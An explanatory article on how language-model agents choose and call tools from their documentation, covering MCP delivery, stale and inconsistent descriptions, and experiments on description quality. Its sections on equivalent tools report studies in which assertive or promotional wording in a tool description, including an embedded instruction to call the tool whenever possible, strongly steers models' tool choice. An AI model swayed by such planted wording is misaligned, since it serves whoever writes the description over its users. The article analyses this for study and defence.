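# Tool and API documentation for language-model agents: why agents depend on it, and what missing, stale or inconsistent documentation does

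## How a language model chooses and calls a tool from its description

A language-model agent carries out a task by repeatedly choosing actions and reading their results. Many of those actions are calls to tools, which are functions or APIs (interfaces through which one program uses another) that do things like search a database or issue a refund. The model learns what a tool does and how to call it from the tool's documentation, which usually consists of a name, a list of parameters and a few sentences of prose. It normally never sees the tool's code, so it has to work out from the documentation which tool fits the request and what to send to it.

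A tool's description can be thin, out of date or wrong. Programmers also work from bad manuals, but a programmer who doubts one can ask a colleague, or may notice after a few days that the numbers look odd. An agent acts on the description within seconds, often with nobody watching. Developers have to decide whether to treat the documentation as finished when the tool ships or keep revising it based on how agents perform with it.

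### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer has given an assistant a weather tool, and a user asks how warm it is in Oslo. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, divides what happens next into five steps.

First, the program around the model sends the user's request together with the definitions of the tools that the model could use. The provider's software turns these definitions into ordinary prompt text. OpenAI inserts them into the system message, the block of instructions that precedes the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the API for its Claude models builds a system prompt from the tool definitions and any instructions the developer has added. The definitions therefore take up room in the context, the limited amount of text that a model can read at once, and the developer pays for them as for any other input.

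By default, the model may then answer directly or call one or more tools. To call the weather tool, it outputs a short structured text with the tool's name and arguments, in effect `get_weather(location="Oslo", units="celsius")`. The function runs only in the third step, when the surrounding program finds it by name and calls it with those arguments. (For some tools, such as web search, the provider runs the call on its own machines, as Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* explains.) The function returns something like `{"temperature": 4}`, and the program sends this back to the model as text, along with the definitions, the original request and the call. In the last step, the model writes its answer or makes another call, which repeats the process.

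A definition for such a tool might look like the following variant of the weather example that providers often use in their guides.

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Returns the temperature at one place at the moment of the call. Does not forecast.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "City name or postal code"
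      },
      "units": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]
      }
    },
    "required": ["location", "units"]
  }
}
```

The program finds the function by its name, so the model has to reproduce the name exactly. The name also hints vaguely at the tool's purpose. The schema, the machine-readable list under `inputSchema`, specifies that a valid call has two required arguments and that the second accepts only two values. Only the description states that the reading is for the present moment, which the model needs to know when deciding whether to call the tool. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, call the name and schema a tool's syntactic interface and the description its semantic contract. The two overlap slightly, since the schema also contains prose such as "City name or postal code".

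Software can enforce a tool's schema but not its prose description. In OpenAI's strict mode, the model's calls reliably follow the schema, so `units="kelvin"` cannot occur if the schema excludes it. But `location="where my sister lives"` is still valid because it is a string. The model depends on the description for anything the schema leaves open, and it may guess when the description is incomplete. Anthropic warns that its smaller Haiku models may infer parameters the user never gave. OpenAI recommends an "intern test", in which the developer checks whether a person could use the function correctly given only the text the model received. If not, OpenAI advises adding the answers to the person's questions to the prompt.

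OpenAI suggests, as a soft limit, offering the model fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn. With a larger catalogue, a developer can hold definitions back and let the model search for them, loading only those that seem relevant. The model then uses the text of a definition both to find the tool and to call it.

### The dependence, stated formally

Let *D* be the text of the catalogue, meaning all the tool documentation in front of the model when it chooses. Let *x* be the user's request plus the calls and results so far, and *c* a possible next call. The model samples its call with probability

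*p*(*c* | *x*, *D*).

The model's weights are fixed during use, so they are part of the function *p*. The tools' code, *C*, is not among the inputs. If two providers publish the same text *D* over different code, *C*₁ and *C*₂, the model's first call has the same distribution in both cases. Code can affect the model's behaviour only through the result it returns, which becomes part of *x* for the next step. If both programs return a plausible number, the model still cannot distinguish them. Shi and colleagues start from the same observation when they model a tool as a pair of description and code, with only the description available to the model while it plans.

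Somebody can therefore change an agent's behaviour without touching any code. Kin Lane, an API industry analyst, draws this conclusion in *MCP Wrote Itself the Deprecation Policy It Has Not Written for You* (2026), arguing that a tool description is "not documentation" but input, a part of the prompt. If the description is reworded, every agent that uses the tool may act differently, while the schema stays identical and the usual checks for breaking changes find nothing. If a provider changes the code but not the description, the model will make the same call as before, even though a different call may now be correct.

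*D* is also the text that the client puts in the prompt, which may differ from what the tool's author wrote. Lane reports that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, lets administrators rename and redescribe tools on servers they do not own, because unclear names make the tools harder for agents to use. Lane takes this as independent proof that the wording matters. It shows at least that a large vendor expects the wording to matter, which is weaker evidence than a measured effect.

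### Other ways to learn what a tool does

A model can also learn how to use a tool through training. It may remember the tool, especially a popular public API, or a developer can fine-tune it (train it further) on examples of correct calls. OpenAI suggests fine-tuning for large numbers of functions or difficult tasks. What a model remembers from training, its parametric knowledge, doesn't cover a company's private tool or one that appeared after training ended. It also goes out of date when the tool changes. Training the model again costs far more than editing a paragraph of documentation, and the edit takes effect as soon as the new text reaches the prompt.

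The source code would settle most questions about what a tool does, but an agent that calls the tool over a network usually has no access to it. A coding agent can sometimes read the code if the tool is a library in the repository where the agent is working, or an open-source server on the same machine. Reading it takes time and context, and the relevant lines may be hard to find. When Shi and colleagues set out to recover the code behind tools on public servers, they found that a tool's behaviour frequently depended on helper functions and calls to external APIs, so the function named after the tool may show little of what the tool does.

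The agent's remaining option is trial and error. Testing a weather lookup by calling it does little harm, but testing a tool that deletes files can destroy data. The agent also learns from a trial only when the result reveals the mistake, as an error message does and a plausible wrong number does not. What it learns normally stays in the context of that run, so the next run starts from the same *D* unless someone has added the lesson to it. Methods that optimise *D* from the results of earlier calls aim to add such lessons.

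### How the Model Context Protocol delivers descriptions

Much of this text now reaches agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for servers to present their tools and tool descriptions. MCP's main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the project's release announcement for the current revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That revision dates from 28 July 2026, and the next is due on 30 March 2027 (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*).

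The client, the part of the agent's software that deals with servers, sends a request called `tools/list`, and the server replies with the definitions of its tools. To use a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments. The specification page that defines these messages, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires every input schema to be a valid schema object, but it asks only that the description be a human-readable account of what the tool does. Of 61,097 MCP tools that Lane catalogued, 58,937 (about 96%) had a prose description. Shi and colleagues point out that MCP has no built-in way to check these descriptions against the code. The specification does tell clients to distrust a tool's annotations, which are optional labels for its behaviour, unless they come from a trusted server. An overview of the previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), states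 that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles by itself.

Changes to a tool's description reach the model less reliably than the original description does. Each tool list includes a number, `ttlMs`, that gives how many milliseconds the client may consider the list fresh. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) expressly describes this number as a hint, not a guarantee, because the server may change its tools before the time is up. If a client fetches the list at noon with a `ttlMs` of 300,000 (five minutes) and the provider changes a tool at 12:02, the client can keep giving the model the old text until 12:05 and still comply with the specification. If the server is unreachable at 12:05, the client may keep the old list for longer.

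A notification can close that gap. A server that has declared support for it should send a `list_changed` message when its tools change, which immediately invalidates the client's copy. However, Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) forbids a server from sending any type of notification that the client has not requested. The message does not list what changed, so the client has to fetch the list again and give the model the new text. The protocol's wording also leaves some doubt about whether a reworded description counts as a change to the list of available tools. Not all clients act on the message, either. One user of the command-line agent from Cursor, a maker of coding software, complained in a forum post, *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, that the program ignored the message until the session restarted.

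Server authors also have no orderly way to give notice before they retire a tool. MCP guarantees at least twelve months between deprecating one of its own features and removing it. In contrast, Lane found that authors can mark a whole server as deprecated in the public registry but not a single tool, and that the registry has no field for the date on which something will stop working.

### Missing, stale and inconsistent descriptions

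The weather tool is enough to show what goes wrong, and the three kinds of defect do not fail in the same way.

If the description is shortened to "Returns the temperature at one place", it no longer tells the model that the tool can't forecast. When a user asks whether there will be ice on the car tomorrow morning, the model may well call `get_weather(location="Oslo", units="celsius")`, receive 4, and reply that there will be no ice. It should have looked for another tool or said that it had none. A careful model might avoid the call because the schema has no date field, but the description doesn't rule it out. The call succeeds and the answer sounds reasonable, so this is a silent failure, meaning a wrong result with no error, refusal or retry to reveal it.

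Even with the full description restored, a call can fail if the provider changes the function to take a latitude and a longitude instead of `location`. The model, with last week's description in its prompt, again sends `location="Oslo"`. The documentation is now stale, meaning that it was correct until the tool changed. The server rejects the argument with what MCP calls a tool execution error, which clients should pass on to the model so that it can correct itself. If the message is helpful, the model can retry with 59.9 and 10.7, delaying the user by a second or two. If the provider had renamed the tool instead, the server would have returned a protocol error for an unknown tool. Clients may pass on protocol errors too, but according to the specification, recovery from them is less likely. If the provider had kept the parameters but begun to return wind chill instead of air temperature,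 the old call would have gone through without an error, even though the documentation was stale.

A description can also be inconsistent with the code. Suppose the schema allows postal codes, but the code has never handled them and treats any string of digits as a weather station number. When a user gives the Oslo postal code 0150, the model follows the schema, sends `location="0150"`, and gets a valid temperature for somewhere else. The correct call was `location="Oslo"`, but nothing in the documentation indicated that. Documentation can also contradict itself, for instance if the description lists only Celsius while the schema allows Fahrenheit. A model has some chance of noticing this kind of conflict because both statements are in its prompt.

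A stale description also contradicts the code, and someone who compares the two only once cannot always tell whether they ever agreed. Shi and colleagues found a mismatch in 9.93% of the 19,200 tools they checked, and they name stale documentation as one of several causes. The repair depends less on how the mismatch arose than on where the faulty text is. Fetching the list again fixes the problem if only the client's copy is old, but if the server's own text is wrong, every new copy will contain the error until somebody rewrites that text.

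## Two experiments that changed the documentation and left the tools alone

If an agent's call depends on the documentation *D* and not directly on the code *C*, a researcher can measure that dependence by changing *D* while keeping *C* the same. Two groups did this. In 2023, one group tested whether a model could use an unfamiliar tool by reading about it, without demonstrations. In 2025, another group gave models two tools that did the same job and reworded the description of one.

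### Manuals against worked examples

In 2023 developers mostly taught models to use tools by example. They put a few solved tasks in the prompt, each with an instruction and the tool calls that carried it out, and hoped the model would extend the pattern to new instructions. In *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*, Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed giving the model a manual instead, which explains what each tool does and how to call it but does not solve any particular task. They use "documentation" to mean only the manual and treat worked examples as the alternative to it, although the model reads both in its prompt.

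Their experiments covered six tasks, three of which came from existing benchmarks. On those three, gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, planned which tools to use. These were its scores out of 100 when the prompt contained no worked examples:

| Benchmark | Tools | Without manual | With manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (science questions, some with images) | 7 | 78.25 | 79.91 |
| TabMWP (arithmetic on tables) | 9 | 84.13 | 92.69 |
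| NLVRv2 (true or false statements about images) | 20 | 0.00 | 63.40 |

On ScienceQA, the model did nearly as well without the manual. On NLVRv2, it had to write a small program using image-processing modules, and it probably scored zero without the manual because nothing in its prompt explained how to write one. Hsieh and colleagues wrote the manual for these modules themselves because the original system relied on examples alone. The model therefore scored 63.40 with a manual written for the experiment, which may be better than the documentation an agent usually gets.

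When the prompt included the manual, examples added little. With no examples, the model did about as well as it did with 16 on TabMWP or 12 on NLVRv2, and better than it did with ten on ScienceQA. Without the manual, its scores dropped sharply on all three benchmarks as the researchers removed examples. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Multi-Tool Users*, published the same year, also found that instructions without examples were enough for competitive performance.

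A model may know a well-known tool from training, so a good score does not prove that it learned anything from the manual. To control for this, Hsieh and colleagues renamed 200 commands from Google Cloud's command-line software. For example, `gcloud compute create NAME`, which creates a virtual machine, became `llmvm compute make NAME`. The commands kept the same logic, and the researchers could reuse Google's real manuals, but the syntax that the model remembered was now wrong. They wrote 50 questions about setting up cloud services, each of which needed at least two commands. The manuals for all 200 commands did not fit in one prompt, so the researchers used a keyword search to select the most relevant ones and cut these to length.

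They scored the answers with F1, a measure that penalises both wrong commands and missing ones. If *P* is the share of the model's commands that are correct and *R* is the share of the required commands that it produced, then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

which is 1 for a perfect answer. The averages over the 50 questions were as follows.

| Model | Neither | Examples only (best result) | Manual only | Manual and examples |
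|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 (an older OpenAI model) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.35 on average |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.42 to 0.44 |

One question involved copying data through a particular port. Given only examples, the model invented the flag `-P`, apparently because the familiar Linux command `scp` has one. Given the manual, it found the right flag, `--port`. It also worked out that it had to create a message topic before sending messages to it, a step the question did not mention.

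A score of 0.45 is still far too low to rely on. The keyword search may have caused some of the errors, since it could miss the right page or lose the relevant part when the text was cut. The test was also easier than using a new tool would be, because the model could still draw on its general knowledge of cloud services. The manual supplied names and syntax, which on this test more than doubled the best score from examples alone.

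Examples do badly here because their number has to grow much faster than the number of tools. A catalogue of *n* tools needs *n* manual entries, but worked examples show tools in combination, and *n* tools form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. That is 21 pairs for the seven ScienceQA tools and 19,900 for the 200 cloud commands, not counting longer sequences or optional flags. Not every pair needs its own example, but a prompt with a handful of examples will leave out most commands. Someone has to choose which examples to include, and Hsieh and colleagues knew of no principled way to do it. The choice matters because scores varied widely with the particular examples used, both with five examples on ScienceQA and with two on NLVRv2.

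The last two tasks, image editing and video tracking, had demonstrations but no scores. The researchers gave gpt-3.5-turbo manuals for vision tools that were too recent to be in its training data. Asked to replace a bench with a blue sofa, the model combined an object detector, a tool that outlines objects and an image generator. Programmers had just built the same combination by hand and released it as Grounded-SAM. The result is striking, but we can't tell from a few successes how often the model would fail.

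### How far the advantage of manuals extends

Hsieh and colleagues also cut the manuals off at different word limits to test whether longer documentation helped. For both models, scores on the cloud questions rose with length up to about 600 words and then fell. The researchers attributed the drop to the models' trouble with long texts and expected it to shrink as models improved. The 600-word figure is specific to those two models and is not a guide to how long documentation should be now.

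More text can still lower the performance of later models, though. *DOCSCHISEL* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added or removed one kind of information at a time in the documentation of 26 office tools. On average, each change raised or lowered the task success rate by 6.34 percentage points. Marking which parameters were required, for example, raised GPT-4o's success rate by 2.50 points on data analysis but lowered it by 5.61 on email. Of the 17 kinds of information tested, 12 had effects in different directions across GPT-4o, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so a developer can't assume that fuller documentation will help every model.

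Examples can also help more than manuals. *Meta-Tool* (2026), a study of small language models, reports average scores over four benchmarks of 25.5% with documentation alone, 42.0% with five examples alone and 47.0% with both. Adding examples to documentation therefore raised the average by 21.5 points, while adding documentation to examples raised it by only 5, the reverse of the result with the cloud commands. The examples helped most where answers had to follow a strict form. They raised the score from 24% to 64% on Spider 2.0, which tests database queries, but added just 4 points for shell commands.

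One possible reason is that examples mainly show a model what an answer should look like, while a manual lists the commands and options that exist. A small model may still need help with the form of its answer after reading the manual. The 2023 finding holds for the setting it was tested in, but it doesn't establish whether developers should write examples or manuals first.

### Two tools that do the same job

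In Hsieh and colleagues' experiments, the model needed the right tools to succeed at all. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, tested which tool a model uses when two would work equally well. They took cases with one request and one suitable tool from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark, and added a second tool with an identical interface and an edited description to each. According to their conference poster, they ran every case twice, once with each tool listed first. A model that ignored the edit would therefore use the two tools equally often over both runs, even if it always picked whichever came first.

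Faghih and colleagues counted a tool as correctly used if the model called it at least once with the right arguments and never with wrong ones. They mostly compare the two tools' usage rates as ratios. The rates need not add up to 100%, since a model can call both tools or neither. If a model made exactly one call per request, a ratio of ten to one would mean that the edited tool got about 91% of the calls.

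Assertive wording had the largest effect of any single edit, making GPT-4.1 use a tool up to seven times as often. One example, which *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) later reused, describes the tool as "the most effective function for this purpose" and includes an instruction to call it whenever possible. Claims that a tool was actively maintained also raised its usage strongly, and mentions of brands such as OpenAI or Google raised it more modestly. With several edits combined in one description, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, used the edited tool more than ten times as often as the original.

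Other edits seem to have mattered less. Faghih and colleagues call the influence of numerical claims subtle. They also tried adding a usage example, changing the description's length, switching between a professional and a casual tone, and making the description multilingual, but they list none of these among the strongest edits when used alone.

They then took the best edit of each type and tested these edits against one another on 17 models, including large and small models, open and proprietary ones, and some trained to reason step by step. Assertive cues and combined edits were the most effective overall. Claims of active maintenance worked especially well on proprietary models. Neither size nor reasoning training protected a model.

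Both tools in the experiment did the same thing, so no choice was wrong and the user lost nothing. The experiment therefore doesn't show that agents prefer a boastful tool to a good one. Some of the edits added claims that would be reasons to prefer a tool if they were true. A sensible programmer picks a library that somebody still maintains, for example, but the model has no way to check that claim.

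The assertive cue raises a different problem, because it is partly an instruction. Developers train models to follow instructions, and honest descriptions also include advice on when to call a tool. The model may have treated the cue more as an instruction than as a claim about the tool, and the experiment's design can't separate the two.

Hsieh and colleagues used manuals that matched the renamed commands, and Faghih and colleagues left both tools with the same function, so neither group gave the models false information about what a tool did. The results show that accurate text can be enough for a model to use a tool, and that wording can determine which tool a model chooses when both do the same thing.

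### Newer models and the same habit

The models named so far from the two experiments are old by 2026 standards, and later ones might no longer favor the edited tools. Wang repeated two of Faghih and colleagues' edits on two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. In each trial, the model had to call exactly one of two tools. Compared with trials where both tools had identical descriptions, the assertive cue raised the rate at which the model picked the edited tool by 49 percentage points for nano and 38 for mini. The combined edit raised it by 49 and 43 points. An even split leaves only 50 points to gain, so nano was picking the edited tool almost every time.

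Wang's main experiment also helps with the question of obedience, because the praise it used contained no instructions and no checkable facts. The effects below are in percentage points and come from 11 kinds of application for nano and three for mini.

| Text added to one of the two descriptions | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Superlative ("A world-class weather forecast tool") | +31 | +39 |
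| Popularity ("A popular weather forecast tool among agent developers") | +18 | +16 |
| Authority ("Vouched for by well-known software architects") | +7 | +24 |
| Promise ("Leave your users delighted") | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | +44 | +43 |
| Checkable fact ("Forecast grid resolution 9 km") | +28 | +40 |

All four kinds of praise together raised how often nano picked the praised tool from 53% to 96%, and how often mini did from 47% to 90%. The promise had little effect on either model. After a correction for multiple tests, neither the promise nor the appeal to authority had a clear effect on nano. A fact that a user could verify was no more effective than a superlative. On further applications that Wang had set aside until the analysis was finalized, the four kinds together still added 35 percentage points for nano and 31 for mini, though no single kind had a clear effect.

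Models differ considerably in how they respond to sales language. In earlier, more exploratory tests, Wang paired a neutral description with a longer one full of sales language. DeepSeek-V3 chose the sales-heavy tool in about 95% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in about 68%. Any one kind of praise alone barely affected Claude's choices, but the order of the tools affected them strongly. When two neutral descriptions were identical, Claude picked the second tool 79% of the time, while the other models in the test mostly picked the first.

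Models also favour some tools over equivalent ones when nobody has edited a description to cause it. *BiasBusters* (2025) tested seven models on a benchmark of interchangeable APIs and found that they tended either to fix on one provider or to favour tools nearer the top of the list. Most of the models had similar preferences, with GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA as exceptions. *Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions* reports that models tend to reuse a tool they chose earlier in a conversation, so a description that leads a model to choose a tool for the first call may also lead it to use that tool for several more.

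The most recent test covers more providers. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, ran five models in August and September 2026: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. They changed one part of a tool's documentation at a time and kept the rest fixed. To separate the effect of the text from that of list position, they modelled the probability that the agent picks tool *i* from a list as

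Pr(*i*) = exp(*βx*ᵢ + *γ*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*βx*ⱼ + *γ*ⱼ).

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if tool *i* has the new version of the text and 0 if it has the old one, *β* measures the effect of the new version, and *γ*ᵢ measures the effect of position *i*. At equal positions, the new version multiplies a tool's odds relative to a rival by *e* to the power *β*.

One change added an explanation of the parameters or returned values to a brief description. In the weather task with three tools, this multiplied the odds that the model chose the tool by about 3 for GPT-5.4 mini (*β* = 1.02) and by about 12 for DeepSeek V4 Pro (*β* = 2.49), with the other three models in between. Across all tasks and models, 21 of 30 estimates differed clearly from zero, and all 21 favoured the fuller description. Unlike Wang's praise, the added text was informative, but the tool with the brief description could have served the request just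 as well.

Changes to the schema had even larger effects. When Li and colleagues offered two email tools and renamed one tool's parameter from `to` to `recipient_id`, the models chose the renamed version in only 1 to 10% of trials, compared with 35 to 51% when the new name was `receiver`. The researchers suggest that `recipient_id` sounds like an internal identifier, whereas the user had supplied an email address. Providers differ widely on such details. Among the 367,174 MCP tools the researchers examined, the 169 named `send_email` had 78 different sets of parameters. The model's choice depends on all the text it sees, including parts written only to specify the format of calls.

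Current models can still choose a tool for its function. When a request included sending a copy to a second person and only one email tool had a parameter for that, all five models chose that tool, even when it was listed second.

Wang tested whether models would choose a praised tool that couldn't do the task, and the results were mixed. Neither OpenAI model ever chose a praised tool that didn't cover the region or language the task required, such as a US-only weather service for a forecast in Nairobi. But when the praised tool had a numerical limit that was too low for the task, praise raised nano's picks of that tool from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. The worst case for nano was a 300 MB file, where one tool had a limit of 5 MB and the other 2 GB. Nano chose the 5 MB tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. Wang split the results by type of limit only after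 seeing the data, and the numerical cases come from only four applications for nano and two for mini, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the contrast between the types of limit.

When Wang removed the praise but kept the numerical limits in prose, nano picked the capable tool 84% of the time, up from 49%. Moving the limits into separate labelled fields as well raised this to 88%.

The objection about old models therefore fails for models up to roughly the GPT-5.4 generation. It may still hold for the strongest models of late 2026, which neither Wang nor Li and colleagues tested. Li and colleagues also turned off or minimized step-by-step reasoning. An agent that reasons before choosing may do better, although the reasoning models of 2025 did not.

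These effects make it harder to learn from evidence how to document tools. A procedure that kept whichever wording attracted the most calls would end up selecting for praise, and in a catalogue of tools with different functions it might send one tool requests meant for another. To avoid this, it would have to judge a description by whether the agent completed the task. Providers who compete for calls, however, have an incentive to add praise. Wang points out that each of them gains by adding it, whatever the others do, but that if all of them add it, their shares of calls return to where they started.

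## Missing information: 856 tool descriptions on public servers

Some providers may overstate what their tools do, but many public descriptions simply leave out information an agent needs. PayPal's official MCP server describes one of its tools only as "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." A model has to guess whether PayPal also emails the invoice to the customer.

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps in the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 MCP servers. Companies such as PayPal, GitHub and Microsoft maintained 23 of the servers, and the open-source community maintained the other 80. The researchers then filled the gaps for a smaller set of tools and measured whether agents completed more tasks.

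### Six components and a score out of five

The researchers identified six components that a description should contain by combining Anthropic's guidance with 15 other sources, including blog posts, Reddit threads and research papers. The last column shows how many of the 856 descriptions fell short on each component.

| Component | What the description should provide | Share that fell short |
|---|---|---|
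| Purpose | What the tool does | 56% |
| Guidelines | When and how to use it | 89.3% |
| Limitations | What it cannot do, and known pitfalls | 89.8% |
| Parameter explanation | What each input means and how it affects the result | 84.3% |
| Length and completeness | Enough sentences for the tool's complexity | 79.1% |
| Examples | Examples that add to the prose | 77.9% |

The standard reflects practitioners' recommendations, and experiments have not shown that all of them help. Nine of the 15 sources recommend stating the tool's purpose and eight recommend explaining its parameters, but only two mention limitations.

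Three small models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Qwen3-30B) scored every description on each component from 1 to 5, using a written rubric. For purpose, a 5 requires a precise account of the tool's function, its behaviour and the data it returns. A basic explanation without details of behaviour earns a 3, and an unclear or absent purpose earns a 1. If the three models give scores *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃, the description has a defect in that component when

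(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃) / 3 < 3.

The three judges gave the tool `airbnb_search` scores of 3, 2 and 3 for purpose. Its average of about 2.7 puts it among the 56% of tools with an unclear purpose, although two of the judges would have passed it. The judges agreed well on five of the components and moderately on examples.

By this measure, 831 of the 856 descriptions (97.1%) had at least one defect. The researchers found no statistically significant advantage for company-run servers over community ones.

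The standard is strict, though, and in places odd. Hasan and colleagues call a defect a "smell", a term software engineers use for a sign of likely trouble that need not be a fault. A description scores 1 for parameters if only the schema explains them, even though the model reads the schema too. The weather tool in the first section explains `location` in its schema, so it would count as defective. The 84.3% figure therefore overstates how often an agent lacks an explanation of the parameters. A one-sentence description also fails on length, however simple the tool is.

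The figure for examples is the hardest to interpret. Under the rubric, the lowest score is only for descriptions that contain examples but no explanation. Few real descriptions look like that, yet the median score for examples was 1 among the tools that the researchers later rewrote. The judges may have penalised descriptions for having no examples, which was not part of the rubric. The 56% for purpose is more worrying, because a basic explanation was enough to pass.

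### What happened when the researchers filled the gaps

These percentages are not failure rates. To measure how the gaps affect agents, Hasan and colleagues rewrote the tool descriptions in MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks that uses 202 tools on 18 servers.

One of these tools looks up historical share prices on Yahoo Finance. Its original description offered a choice between a `period` parameter and "start and end", without making clear that the last two were parameters or what date format they took. Hasan and colleagues describe how an agent asked about last March might set a long period and download several years of prices, because the description doesn't explain how to specify the dates. The answer may still be right, but it takes longer and costs more.

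GPT-4.1-mini drafted each new description from the old text and the schema. For every tool, the researchers then wrote at least one task that should succeed and one that should produce an error or an empty result, and ran the tasks with Claude. A request for Salesforce's share price on a single day returned an empty result because the tool needs different start and end dates. GPT-4.1-mini used the logs to write examples and complete the limitations, so the final text contained some facts that nobody could have found by editing the old description.

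The three judges gave the new descriptions median scores between 4.7 and 5. These scores are weak evidence, since GPT-4.1-mini wrote the descriptions to the same rubric and was also one of the judges. The benchmark results are better evidence because scripts check whether the agent met each of a task's requirements, and a task counts as a success only if all its checks pass.

| Model | Success before | Success after | Steps per task before | Steps per task after |
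|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.18% | 29.44% | 5.24 | 8.08 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.91% | 25.97% | 7.78 | 14.06 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.68% | 25.25% | 7.33 | 14.79 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.58% | 21.21% | 9.46 | 6.97 |

Across the four models, the median gain in success rate was 5.85 percentage points, and the median rise in steps was 67.46%. Dividing steps by success rate gives the number of steps an agent takes per completed task. For GPT-4.1, this hardly changed (29 before and 27 after), because its success rate rose roughly in proportion to its steps. For GLM-4.5, it doubled from 30 to 59. These figures don't include the extra text in the longer descriptions, which the model has to read at every step.

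Some of the additional steps helped an agent pass more checks without completing the task. In one map task, Qwen3-Next-80B took 19 steps instead of 9 and passed 10 of 11 checks instead of 8, but both runs counted as failures.

All four models improved at finance, by 15 to 32.5 points, but the median gain across the 23 combinations of model and subject that ran was only 2.57 points. Success rates fell in four combinations, which Hasan and colleagues report as 16.67% of cases, counting all 24 that were planned. Three of these declines were small, amounting to a single task each, judging by the number of tasks in each subject. Two of the four were in web search, where the researchers had to replace the original search server because it limited queries. Qwen3-Next-80B used the replacement both before and after the rewrite, and its success at web search rose from 0% to 7.27%.

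A larger weakness is that Hasan and colleagues ran only Qwen3-Next-80B with both sets of descriptions under the same conditions. For the other three models, they took the "before" figures from the benchmark's original publication. Qwen3-Next-80B gained 5.63 points, close to the median for all four, which makes the overall gain more credible. But it was also the only model that took fewer steps with the new descriptions, and the only one that received a shortened version of them, without parameter explanations or examples. Its steps may have fallen because of the shorter text, the model itself or the matched conditions, and there isn't enough data to tell which.

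### Why shorter text often did as well

The researchers next removed components from the new descriptions for five combinations of subject and model. The full descriptions had helped in some of these combinations and not in others. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the original descriptions in the first row.

| Text in the prompt | Finance, GPT-4.1 | Navigation, GPT-4.1 | Repositories, Qwen3-Coder | 3D design, Qwen3-Coder | Web search, GLM-4.5 |
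|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description | 40.00 | 8.89 | 3.03 | 26.32 | 27.27 |
| All five new components | 57.50 | 31.00 | 18.20 | 21.10 | 18.18 |
| All except examples | 55.00 | 26.70 | 21.21 | 21.10 | 12.73 |
| Purpose and guidelines | 67.50 | 20.00 | 18.20 | 15.80 | 12.73 |
| Purpose and limitations | 47.50 | 24.50 | 18.20 | 21.05 | 16.36 |
| Purpose and examples | 62.50 | 17.80 | 18.20 | 26.32 | 10.91 |
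| Purpose and parameters | 40.00 | 20.00 | 6.06 | 15.80 | 18.18 |

(Length has no row because it has no text of its own.)

No version of the descriptions was best in every case. On finance, GPT-4.1 did best with only the purpose and guidelines, and the share-price tool may show why. Its new guidelines included advice to set the end date a day later than expected, because the tool returns the previous day's closing price. A model that follows this advice gets the right day. The new limitations included a sentence about a "contradiction" that "requires disambiguation" before anyone relied on the tool for prices within a day. GPT-4.1-mini had apparently detected a conflict in its material and reported it without resolving it. Removing that sentence made the description shorter and clearer.

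For each of the five combinations, Hasan and colleagues compared the full text with the best reduced version. In total, agents solved 61 of 192 tasks with the reduced versions and 57 with the full text, including 46 that they solved with both. The reduced versions had an advantage because the researchers chose them after seeing their scores on the same tasks. Leaving out the examples made no statistically significant difference either, but with 19 to 55 tasks in each subject, only a large difference would have been significant. The results support trying a short version first, but they don't prove that examples are useless.

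Hasan and colleagues suggest that MCP should replace its single description field with a separate field for each component. An agent short of context could then load the purpose of every tool and fetch the other fields only for the tools it decides to use. Their client already switched between versions this way, without any change to the servers.

### A second survey, with different categories

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger survey in *From Docs to Descriptions*. They collected 10,831 MCP servers in March 2025, extracted the tools from the source code, and had GPT-4o-mini compare each description with its code and list any problems. They then grouped similar problems into 18 categories under four headings: accuracy, functionality, completeness and conciseness.

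The most common problem was a repeated tool name, with 7,894 cases, or about 73% of servers if each case is a different server. Names like `read_file` are harmless on one server but confusing to an agent connected to several. The next most common problems were confusing descriptions of what a tool does (3,572 cases), incorrect explanations of what a parameter means (3,449), and missing descriptions of the returned values (3,093). In 2,972 cases, the description did not mention when to use the tool.

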